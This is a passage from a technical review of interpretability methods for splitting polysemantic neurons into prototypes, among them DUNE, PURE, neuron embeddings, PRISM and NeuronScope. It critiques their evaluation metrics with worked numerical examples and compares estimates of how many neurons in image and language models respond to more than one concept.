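Random division is therefore the most important comparison. When Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights among random groups, coherence was 35.7, no better than for the original neurons, and one-concept prediction rose only to 13.4. Having more and smaller neurons does not fully explain DUNE's results. The contribution vectors must contain information about what the images show, as one would expect if different concepts often reach a neuron through different inputs.

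The results varied between networks. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, DUNE did even better, with a coherence of 71.1, a prediction score of 42.9 and the highest win rate from the judges, 79.1%. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but the prediction score rose only from 18.2 to 18.5, while a sparse autoencoder reached 33.0. The judges ranked DUNE fourth of six on ConvNeXtV2 and third on the larger DINOv2-L/14.

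In the stability test, DUNE scored 91.7%, the most stable sparse autoencoder 86.9%, and the least stable 13%. The comparison is uneven because each autoencoder started from different random values in each run, while DUNE has no random start. DUNE's parts also only had to match other parts of the same neuron.

### Scoring clusters in the space that made them

Bağcı and colleagues tried other versions of DUNE, which show how misleading a score can be when it uses the same embedding as the clustering. Two of these versions cluster the layer's raw activations, and each new neuron then measures how well an image's activations match a cluster's centre.

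| How the new neurons were built | Coherence | One-concept prediction | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution vectors, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |
| Contribution vectors, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Raw activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Raw activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |

The two versions built from raw activations have by far the highest coherence, yet the judges ranked one of them below random division. The ranks don't show how large the gaps are. Coherence is high almost by construction for these versions, because the top images of such a neuron are those closest to a certain direction in the activation space, and the coherence score measures how close images are to one another in that same space. If every top image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that direction and the images otherwise differ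 at random, any two of them have a similarity of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whatever they show.

One-concept prediction doesn't have this problem, because it uses SigLIP to determine what an image contains. Contribution vectors do clearly better on that measure. The experiment doesn't prove that they are the better thing to cluster, since the versions with raw activations also calculate their new neurons differently. But it does show that judging by coherence alone would have led to the wrong choice.

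A similar problem seems to affect an earlier result on text. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) clustered the texts that activate neurons in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using the same product of weights and inputs as DUNE. Clusters were tighter with the weights than with inputs alone (a typical distance within clusters of 0.21, compared with 0.31) and farther apart (0.73, compared with 0.63). Foote concludes that the weighted version better captures the similarity between texts.

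But each pair of distances appears to have been measured in its own space, and multiplying by weights changes distances whether or not it improves the clusters. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. If the neuron's weights are 10 and 1, the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their distance shrinks to 0.02. Applying a third measure, such as an independent text encoder, to both sets of clusters would have made the comparison fair.

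PURE's main test avoids the problem because it clusters credits and then scores those clusters in CLIP's embedding space. The problem would return if CLIP were also used to produce the clusters. A researcher should score clusters in a separate embedding, and should also score random clusters of the same sizes to measure how much splitting alone improves the score.

### Removing an object from a caption

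Steering, which changes a model's output by altering its internal activations, tests the parts without relying on any embedding. Bağcı and colleagues steered LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them, to try to make it leave one object out of a description.

For a picture with a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake and calculated how much each part pushed the answer towards "Yes" rather than "No". They selected the parts with the largest effects until these made up a fixed share of the total effect, then set their activations to zero or to a negative value. The model then described the picture again. They repeated this for 2,955 combinations of picture and object, and measured how often the object disappeared from the description and how many of the other objects stayed.

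| Altered units | Target removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons, best setting | 55% | 41% |
| Best sparse autoencoder, best setting | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE, parts behind 80% of the push | 54% | 67% |
| DUNE, parts behind all of the push | 69% | 56% |

At about the same removal rate, DUNE kept the most other objects. The last row shows its best setting, judged by the product of the two percentages. Even at that setting, descriptions lost nearly half of the other objects they had mentioned.

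The examples also show that removing the name of an object doesn't remove all of the model's information about it. Without the parts behind "dog", the model described a bird in the dog's place. A train became a tractor of the same colours on a gravel path, and a pizza became a flatbread with the same toppings.

These results show that DUNE's parts are useful for analyzing the model. The results are weaker evidence that the clusters of any one neuron are right, because the method selects parts from many neurons at once. Splitting neurons also allows a finer selection, whatever the split is based on. The comparison didn't include randomly split neurons, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the finer selection alone.

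### Language models and the activation threshold

DUNE's steps work unchanged on language models, but the results are mixed. Bağcı and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, and compared it with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, similar networks that imitate a whole layer's calculation. The table gives scores for layer 16.

| Test | Original neurons | DUNE | Best other method |
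|---|---|---|---|
| A description predicts which texts activate the unit | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| A model finds the one text in five that doesn't belong | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| An embedding separates activating texts from others | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| A description predicts how strongly the unit activates | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

In the second test, guessing would score 20, so the judge could barely tell what DUNE's parts had in common.

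Bağcı and colleagues favour the explanation that most of DUNE's parts are slightly active nearly all the time. In the toy neuron, the dog part still has an activation of 2 on a teapot. A sparse autoencoder sets most such small values to zero. The first test normally counts a unit as active when it exceeds 1% of its maximum activation, so a text about teapots could enter the test as an example of the dog part.

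Raising the threshold changed the results. When a text had to reach 25% of the maximum to count as active, DUNE scored 85.5 on the first test, the highest of any method at that threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it scored 38.3 on the second test, but one sparse autoencoder still did better, with 42.6.

A higher threshold makes the test fairer to DUNE but also easier, because it excludes the moderate activations that people and models find hardest to predict. The fourth test includes activations of all strengths, and DUNE had the highest score there, although 8.3 out of 100 is low. But in Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, a sparse autoencoder scored 7.1 on that test and DUNE scored 4.9.

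The parts do make some neurons easier to understand. An automated description of Gemma's neuron 139 was "software development and troubleshooting", although the texts that activated it most also included lines of dialogue. DUNE split the neuron into 24 parts. The eight parts with descriptions include ones for the opening lines of scripts, font sizes in web pages and the Middle East. The number of parts depends on the clustering settings, so the neuron doesn't necessarily detect 24 different things.

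### When causes and concepts come apart

PURE and DUNE assume that separate concepts use separate inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and we look at its contributions on two kinds of patch.

| Situation | First kind of patch | Second kind of patch | Clusters | Things detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and teapots, each with its own input | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 2 | 2 |
| Dog heads facing left and right, each with its own input | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 2 | 1 |
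| Cats and cars, with one input that responds to both | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows contain the same numbers, so clustering by cause can't distinguish unrelated concepts from facets of one concept that reach the neuron through separate pathways. The dog-head detector in InceptionV1, with its mirrored pathways, is a real example of this. Someone still has to look at the patches and decide whether both clusters show the same thing.

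In the third row, the input is polysemantic, so the neuron above it responds to the same mixture. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in a circuit can be polysemantic too. Under Hesse and colleagues' definition, the neuron above would not be polysemantic, because its credits are the same for both classes. They note that their method doesn't cover every form of polysemanticity.

Following the credit down another layer might help, since the shared input may have separate inputs for cats and cars. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits in future work. But going further down also separates patches that belong together. In layers near the pixels, two photographs of the same dog in different positions activate edge detectors in different places, so their causes differ. The number of layers followed therefore affects how finely the patches are divided, much as the distance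 threshold does in ordinary clustering.

Clustering by cause and clustering by appearance sometimes give different results for the same neuron. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, including the blades of toy windmills and the ears of dogs. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, while PURE groups them together. Dreyer and colleagues consider this a weakness of using CLIP as the standard, and ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different to people or what is different to the network. PURE's clusters can also be wrong. Many of neuron 614's top images show lacewings, which are insects, and many of neuron 1055's show buckeyes, which are nuts. PURE assigns nearly identical credits to photographs from one such class, so they form one tight cluster and all the other images end up in the second.

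The disagreement matters for choosing which neurons to study. Gupta and Kumar suggest using their Polysemanticity Index to screen a layer quickly, then applying a method such as PURE to the neurons that score highest. Because the index depends on the patches' CLIP embeddings, it could flag neuron 271, which may have only one cause. It could also miss a neuron whose patches look alike but activate it through separate routes in the network.

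Wiring could also help resolve the dispute over the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. If cat detectors drive it on cat pictures and car detectors drive it on car pictures, its contribution vectors should form two clusters. If it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, the same inputs should drive it on both kinds of picture, and the vectors should form one cluster. One cluster would not prove that the neuron detects V shapes, though, because those inputs might themselves respond to both cats and cars. The next step would be to test each input on V shapes that are not part of a cat or a car.

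## Prototypes of neurons in language models

The steps for finding a neuron's prototypes are the same in a language model as in an image classifier: collect the inputs that activate the neuron most, embed them, cluster them and describe each cluster. Some steps are harder with text, because it isn't obvious where a snippet should start and end, and two snippets can share a topic without sharing the word the neuron responds to. Describing the clusters is easier, though, because another language model can read the snippets and write the description.

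A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers. Attention steps move information between tokens, and the blocks between these steps process each token separately. The neurons are in these blocks. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as one column of the first weight matrix in such a block, together with the nonlinearity that follows.

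### Where to cut the text

A neuron in GPT-2 or Llama can respond only to the current token and the ones before it, so its receptive field runs from the beginning of the text to the activating token. Foote ends each snippet at that token. A website with the results shows five more tokens after it to help the reader, but they can't have affected the activation.

There is no equally good rule for where a snippet should begin. A neuron might respond to "bank" only in texts about rivers, and if the text mentions the river 200 tokens earlier, a short snippet leaves that mention out.

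PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), cuts text into 512-token excerpts, so it doesn't have to choose where each one should begin. It ranks the excerpts by the neuron's average activation. This favours excerpts that keep the neuron slightly active throughout over those with a single word that activates it strongly, much as averaging over an image favours things that fill the picture. The effect is larger for text because an excerpt has about ten times as many positions as a 7-by-7 grid.

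### Topic and trigger

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one embedding, which mostly reflects the text's topic. But a neuron may respond to something much smaller, such as a single word. The table shows four snippets that activate an invented neuron, which responds to the word "because" and to prices. Each row lists the neuron's inputs at the snippet's last token.

| Snippet | Legal topic | Cooking topic | "Because" | Price |
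|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling ending in "because" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipe ending in "because" | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Court ruling ending in a price | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Recipe ending in a price | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The neuron's weights | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The neuron has an activation of 8 on all four snippets. The two court rulings have a cosine similarity of 0.69, while the two snippets ending in "because" have a similarity of 0.31. Clustering these lists would produce a legal prototype and a cooking prototype, although neither topic affects the neuron's activation.

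To solve this, Foote multiplies each number by the neuron's weight for it before clustering, the same calculation that gives DUNE's contribution vectors. Foote calls the result a neuron embedding. In the example, the topics disappear because their weights are 0. The two snippets ending in "because" now have a similarity of 1 and the two court rulings have a similarity of 0, so clustering finds the two things the neuron responds to.

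An outside sentence encoder can't make this correction, because the neuron has no weights for the encoder's outputs. But the encoder may produce similar outputs for two snippets that mean the same thing in different words.

Foote did not compare neuron embeddings with an outside encoder, and the comparison with unweighted inputs doesn't show which clusters are better. The main support for weighting is therefore the reasoning above.

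The reasoning also has a gap. In the example, each number stands for one recognisable thing, but the numbers that a language model passes between its layers need not. Rotating them all, along with every weight that reads or writes them, would leave the model's output the same, given a small adjustment to the normalisation step. But the rotation can change the clusters. Suppose a neuron has weights of (1, 1), and two snippets give it (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both activate it at 2, and their neuron embeddings, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have a similarity of 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the weights are (1.41, 0) and the snippets are (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). Both activations are still 2, but both neuron embeddings are now (2, 0). The same neuron appears to have two causes before the rotation and one after it. This matters less when the inputs come straight from other neurons, because the nonlinearity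 gives each of those numbers a separate role.

### Rare behaviour in GPT-2 small

Foote ran 10,000 texts through GPT-2 small and kept up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. Foote took the first 100 instead of the 100 strongest, to include more examples with activations below the maximum. Agglomerative clustering then merged examples until the clusters were more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance.

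A neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. These two were close together in the record of successive merges. Such a record helps to separate facets of one concept from unrelated concepts. Foote found that neurons with several related behaviours were common in GPT-2 small.

Another neuron had almost 50 examples of its main behaviour for each example of a second one. Someone reading the examples would probably stop after a few dozen and call the neuron monosemantic. Clustering many examples reveals the second behaviour if the algorithm keeps tiny clusters, but a random sample of 100 examples would still miss it about one time in seven. Foote suggests that clustering examples from many activation levels would reduce the risk of the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

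### Letting a language model write the description

Researchers at OpenAI made automatic descriptions popular in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), more than 1,000 neurons got descriptions with a correlation of at least 0.8, but for the vast majority the description did not capture what the neuron did. One reason is that each neuron got only one description, however many things it responded to.

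PRISM gives each neuron five. It works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's average activation on each excerpt from C4, a large collection of web text.
2. Keep the top 1% of excerpts and pick one at every step of 0.001 percentage points, which gives 1,000 excerpts.
3. Embed each excerpt with a sentence encoder, gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct.
4. Run k-means on the embeddings with k = 5.
5. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most activating excerpts of each cluster and ask for a short description of what they share.

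In a collection of a million excerpts, the top 1% contains 10,000, and PRISM would take every tenth. Taking the 1,000 most activating excerpts would cover only the top 0.1%. The wider range makes the set more likely to include a second concept that activates the neuron slightly less.

The clustering step doesn't use the activations, so it is likely to group excerpts by topic. The labelling step can partly make up for this, because PRISM puts square brackets around the tokens with the highest activations. However, it brackets the top tenth of each excerpt, which can be about 50 tokens, so a single word that the neuron responds to may be hidden among dozens of irrelevant ones. Gemini is also instructed to look for overarching concepts and not to quote or list words from the texts. This suits a neuron that responds to a topic, but it discourages the right label for a neuron that responds to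 a particular word.

PRISM takes about nine minutes per neuron on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 14,336 neurons in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 90 days. As the labelling model, Qwen3 32B, which anyone can download, did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but smaller models tried early on gave generic descriptions.

### The description score

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it. They compare the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts, using two measures. The first is AUROC, here the probability that a text written from the description activates the neuron more than a random one. The second is the mean activation difference:

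MAD = (average on the written texts − average on the random texts) / standard deviation on the random texts

When they compare PRISM with earlier methods, they report how often MAD is positive instead of its average.

They tested neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2. For nearly every model, they chose 60 neurons or features at random, 20 from each of three layers. The table gives the average AUROC. The first row shows the best earlier method for each model: OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL, one from the research lab Transluce for Llama, Output-Centric for GPT-2 Small and Neuronpedia for Gemma. These methods write a single description per neuron or feature.

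| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama neurons | GPT-2 Small features | Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last row. In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had a positive MAD for 92% of neurons, compared with 65% for OpenAI's descriptions. But PRISM has five chances to find a good description, while the other methods have only one. PRISM's descriptions, compared one at a time, do no better than OpenAI's on GPT-2 XL and worse than those of the best earlier method on the other three models.

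*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* checks how much taking the best of five descriptions raises the score. It gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons. Their average AUROC was 0.52, about what guessing would give, but the best of the five averaged 0.65, as high as OpenAI's single description of the right neuron. PRISM's 0.85 is far above 0.65, so its descriptions do contain information about GPT-2 XL's neurons. A fair comparison would have let the earlier methods write five descriptions too.

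A baseline called MaxAct comes closest to testing whether clustering helps. It gives a language model the five most activating excerpts and the same instructions as PRISM, but without clustering. On Llama's neurons, MaxAct scored 0.54, against 0.52 for PRISM's average description. However, MaxAct used a different Gemini model from PRISM and produced only one description per neuron, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

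The score of 0.43 for Gemma is odd, because an irrelevant description should score about 0.5. The written texts probably differ from the random ones in style, subject matter or some other general way that lowers these features' activations.

A wrong description can also get a high description score. Suppose a neuron responds to "because", but PRISM describes it as "legal reasoning". A language model asked for texts about legal reasoning will use "because" often, so the texts will activate the neuron and the description will score well. Replacing every "because" with "since" in those texts would expose the mistake.

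Kopf and colleagues also sampled excerpts from further down the activation ranking. When they used the whole top quarter of activations instead of the top 1%, the best description still averaged 0.85. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, it averaged 0.69, barely above the result for other neurons' descriptions. Widening the sample to the top quarter doesn't seem to lower the score, while the weakest activations seem to contain little that a short description can capture.

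### Five clusters for every neuron

PRISM's second measure, the polysemanticity score, is the average cosine similarity between sentence-encoder embeddings of the five descriptions, taken over all ten pairs. A *low* score means that the neuron is polysemantic. The name is easy to misread, and one passage of the paper states this relationship backwards.

Kopf and colleagues use this score to handle neurons that respond to only one concept. K-means still divides such a neuron's excerpts into five clusters, but the five descriptions should be similar, so the score should be high. This worked for a Gemma feature whose descriptions all mentioned time and differed only in context.

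The method works less well if the clusters follow topics. For a neuron that responds to "because", the clusters might hold texts about law, cooking, sport, medicine and travel. If the labelling model identifies what the texts share, all five descriptions mention reasons. Otherwise, the descriptions name five unrelated topics, and a monosemantic neuron gets a score typical of a polysemantic one.

Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL may be such a case. OpenAI had listed it as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. But articles and numbers both come before nouns, and people often use both when recounting an experience. Testing the neuron on "a" and "two" in impersonal texts would help show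 whether it has one role or several.

The same doubt applies to Llama's scores across a whole set of neurons. In the other models, a neuron's five descriptions were clearly more alike than five drawn at random, but in Llama they were often hardly more alike. Llama's neurons could be unusually polysemantic. However, the descriptions had an average AUROC of only 0.52, so many of them may be wrong, and wrong descriptions that are unrelated to each other also produce a low score.

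Even with perfect descriptions, the score depends on how k-means happens to allocate its five clusters. Suppose a neuron responds to two things, and two descriptions have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same thing and 0.2 otherwise. If four clusters go to one thing and one to the other, six of the ten pairs of descriptions match and the score is 0.68. If the split is three to two, four pairs match and the score is 0.52.

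Seven people checked the scores for eight neurons and features. They saw the same five clusters of text as the language model, wrote their own descriptions and rated how well these fitted together, from 0 to 1. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, people's rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38, and Kopf and colleagues report strong agreement overall. This suggests the score reflects how varied the clusters look to people. The comparison can't show that PRISM divided the excerpts correctly, because the participants worked with clusters PRISM had already made.

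Changing the number of clusters, k, doesn't remove the difficulty. With more clusters, the best description improved but the average one got worse. Kopf and colleagues attribute the improvement to finer patterns, but the best of ten descriptions would tend to beat the best of five even if all were random. They acknowledge that a fixed number of descriptions may not cover all of a neuron's concepts, or even its main ones. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object that preset numbers make a method less general and harder to apply to large models. Their method chooses the number automatically for each neuron, but it is for vision networks.

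### Clustering explanations in NeuronScope

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, reverse the order of the steps. They have a language model explain the snippets first, then cluster the explanations. Four agents, most of them running on GPT-4o, divide the work:

- The hypothesis agent reads highly activating snippets and drafts broad explanations that keep every plausible cue.
- The decomposition agent splits the drafts into sentences with one condition each, all beginning "This neuron activates when".
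- The clustering agent embeds these sentences and groups them with HDBSCAN, which needs only two sentences to form a cluster. The sentence nearest a cluster's centre represents it.
- The refinement agent rewrites each representative sentence up to five times. Each time it proposes eight versions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

Given a version, a fine-tuned Llama model predicts the neuron's activation on texts that were not used in the drafting. The version's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

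Clustering explanations avoids the topic problem, since an explanation about the word "because" is the same whether the text came from a recipe or a court ruling. HDBSCAN also doesn't need a preset number of clusters. But the result now depends on the hypothesis agent's draft. If the agent misses a concept, later steps are unlikely to recover it, and if it words one concept in two ways, that concept may end up in two clusters.

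For neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronScope found three patterns. The first is common words with deliberately altered spelling, such as extra letters, accents or odd capitals. The second is irregular strings of letters that aren't based on a recognisable word. The third is unusual runs of vowels or consonants inside words, especially at the beginning or end. Liu and colleagues present the neuron as polysemantic, and the clusters are well separated in their plot. However, the plot shows distances between the explanations, not between the snippets or their causes. All three patterns also involve unusual spelling, so they could equally be facets of one concept.

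A complete example, for neuron 8893 in the same layer, shows that concepts can be repeated or lost between the drafts and the final explanations. One of the three drafts says that the neuron responds to words like "calculate" and "compute". The decomposition agent turned this into two sentences, which is enough to form a cluster, but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation. Three of the six concern the symbol # or the beginning of a comment in computer code. The number of explanations therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many things the neuron detects.

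Liu and colleagues analysed the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table shows their results averaged over the layers.

| Model | Score before refinement | Score after refinement | Explanations per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.3 |

Refinement raised the score in every layer. Some of the gain may come from selection, since the refinement agent picks the best of up to 40 versions by the same measure. The final score will be somewhat too high if it is computed on the same texts used for selection. Scoring on new texts would give an estimate of the gain without this bias.

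Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with earlier work by showing its descriptions of five Llama neurons beside those from Transluce's method, but they give no scores. For neuron 12085 in layer 5, Transluce's method describes the neuron as responding to the names of particular American towns, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town anywhere in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so they don't describe three separate concepts. The last also conflicts with the earlier description, and testing the neuron on a few texts about Nairobi or Lyon would show which is right.

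One explanation of neuron 12241 in layer 10 is about combining a "rabadon" with a "void staff", two items from a video game. This is so specific that it probably comes from one or two conversations in the data. The earlier method describes the neuron as responding to words that link items in a series or combination, which is vaguer but would cover that case too.

### Wrong descriptions and missing ones

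A set of descriptions can fail because one of them is wrong or because the set leaves something out. The three methods are better at detecting wrong descriptions than omissions.

| Method | Sign of a wrong description | Sign of a missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron embeddings | None, since the method writes no descriptions | A small extra cluster, if the examples include the behaviour |
| PRISM | Texts written from it activate the neuron no more than random texts | None |
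| NeuronScope | Predicted activations don't match real ones | A lower correlation, if the test texts include the missing concept |

PRISM's average score can even be higher for a set of descriptions that misses a concept. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and teapots, and a correct description of either scores 0.95 while a wrong one scores 0.5. Five descriptions of dogs average 0.95. A set with one description of dogs, one of teapots and three wrong ones averages 0.68, although it covers both concepts. The best-of-five score is 0.95 for both sets, so it doesn't show which one is more complete either.

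NeuronScope's score depends on which texts it uses. Suppose 10% of the texts mention dogs, another 10% mention teapots, and the neuron is fully active on both and inactive otherwise. The description "dogs" then has a correlation of 0.67 with the activations, and "dogs or teapots" has a correlation of 1. The lower correlation shows that "dogs" is incomplete, but it also gives the refinement agent a reason to merge the two concepts that the earlier steps separated. Scoring "dogs" only on texts from its own cluster would remove that reason, but the score would no longer show that the description is incomplete. The paper describes the score in both ways.

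*FADE* (2025) proposes four measures that can distinguish the two failures. *Clarity* tests whether texts written from a description activate the neuron, much like PRISM's description score. *Responsiveness* tests whether existing texts that match the description activate it. *Purity* tests whether the texts that strongly activate the neuron match the description. *Faithfulness* tests whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's output in the way the description suggests. For the dog-and-teapot neuron, "dogs" would score high on clarity and responsiveness but low on purity, because half of the strongly activating texts are about teapots. A wrong description would score low on all three.

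FADE scores one description at a time, but its purity metric would also work for a set of descriptions if a text counted as a match whenever any of them fit. The next step would then be to cluster the strongly activating texts that matched none of them. This requires reliable matching. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes descriptions in a structured language instead of free sentences, has a model rate each match as 0, 1 or 2. Its calculation leaves out texts rated 1, which are partial matches and often the informative ones.

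A description can also be accurate but too broad to distinguish its feature from others. McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that many different features can share the same explanation. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) tests descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, which is a harder test than using random texts. For the neuron that responds to "because", these sentences would include court rulings without that word, for which the description "legal reasoning" wrongly predicts activation.

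Sometimes no short description is quite right. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) searched 36 sparse autoencoders for features that detect a token's first letter. Across the 26 letters, the tokens that activated a feature approximately matched the tokens starting with its letter in only 5% of cases. The features had learned something closer to "the letter near the start", with a boundary that also depended on the token's language. Someone who expected a first-letter detector might mistake the extra tokens for a second concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends grading a description by how well it matches the neuron's activations, rather than by its similarity to a supposedly correct description.

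None of these papers compares PRISM, NeuronScope and neuron embeddings directly. Their scores aren't comparable either, both because PRISM averages activations over long texts while NeuronScope correlates predictions with real activations, and because they study different neurons. A direct comparison would give all three methods the same snippets for the same neurons, have one language model write an equal number of descriptions for each method, and score each set of descriptions as a whole on new texts.

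## How many neurons need more than one prototype

Estimates of the share of neurons that respond to more than one thing range from about one in ten to almost nine in ten. The high figures come mostly from image networks and the low ones from recent language models. The studies also use different definitions of a neuron and of what counts as one thing, which explains much of the gap.

### Image networks

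Nguyen and colleagues saw several facets only in neurons from the third layer up. A likely reason is that the receptive fields of earlier layers are too small to hold a whole pepper or shopfront.

Mixed neurons seem common near the end of a network. O'Mahony and colleagues found that most of the late-layer neurons they examined were somewhat polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index was higher in the last stage of ResNet-50 than in the stage before it. The index's label score may partly explain this increase, since the last stage separates the classes more sharply.

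DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, found more than one prototype for 673 of the 768 neurons (88%) in a layer of DINOv2-B/14. Its clustering algorithm could return a single cluster for a neuron, so this figure is stronger evidence than a count from a method that always returns at least two. La Rosa and colleagues got a similar share, 85%, by judging neurons over their full range of activations.

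But late layers need not be mixed. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

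If these results hold up, late layers in older classifiers are mixed largely because of how those networks were designed, and figures for one architecture are a poor guide to another. But "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and readers in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found shared patterns even for random directions in BERT. The retrained network's neurons need to be compared with random directions too, by judges who don't know which images come from real neurons.

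### Language models

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand in language models, because many neurons are polysemantic. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that study's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

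Cammarata's new estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It covers *poles*, meaning that it treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate things to explain:

| Share of poles | Description |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and warns that they depend on where one sets the cutoff. Including weak activations tends to add related things. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Errors in the tools can instead make related jobs look unrelated. One tool did this with the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

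A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), traced which earlier parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. It then clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. A description can score this well and still miss a prototype. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado in 90% of the passages that activate it and to tornadoes in the other 10%. If half the test passages activate the neuron, a judge given a description that mentions only Colorado gets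 90% of those right and nearly all of the random ones, or about 95% overall.

A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then substituted the simulated values. This repaired 73% of the damage that their procedure could repair. A description that omitted a frequent second prototype would be unlikely to achieve this, because the simulated neuron would be inactive on some of the text where its activation improves the model's predictions. The test could still miss the omission of a rare prototype.

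### Sparse is not the same as clean

Tigges and colleagues also report that few neurons matter at any one moment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

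inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction in the largest model could therefore mean reading hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every one of them had a single clear meaning.

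A neuron's sparsity also doesn't determine how many prototypes it needs. A neuron that responds strongly to dogs and to teapots, but to nothing else, is very sparse because it is inactive on nearly every token, yet it needs two prototypes.

The router also complicates counts in mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so a neuron that would respond to both recipes and court rulings may receive only recipes. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This might not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, but inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on that model. Cammarata's 90% figure had also not been tested yet.

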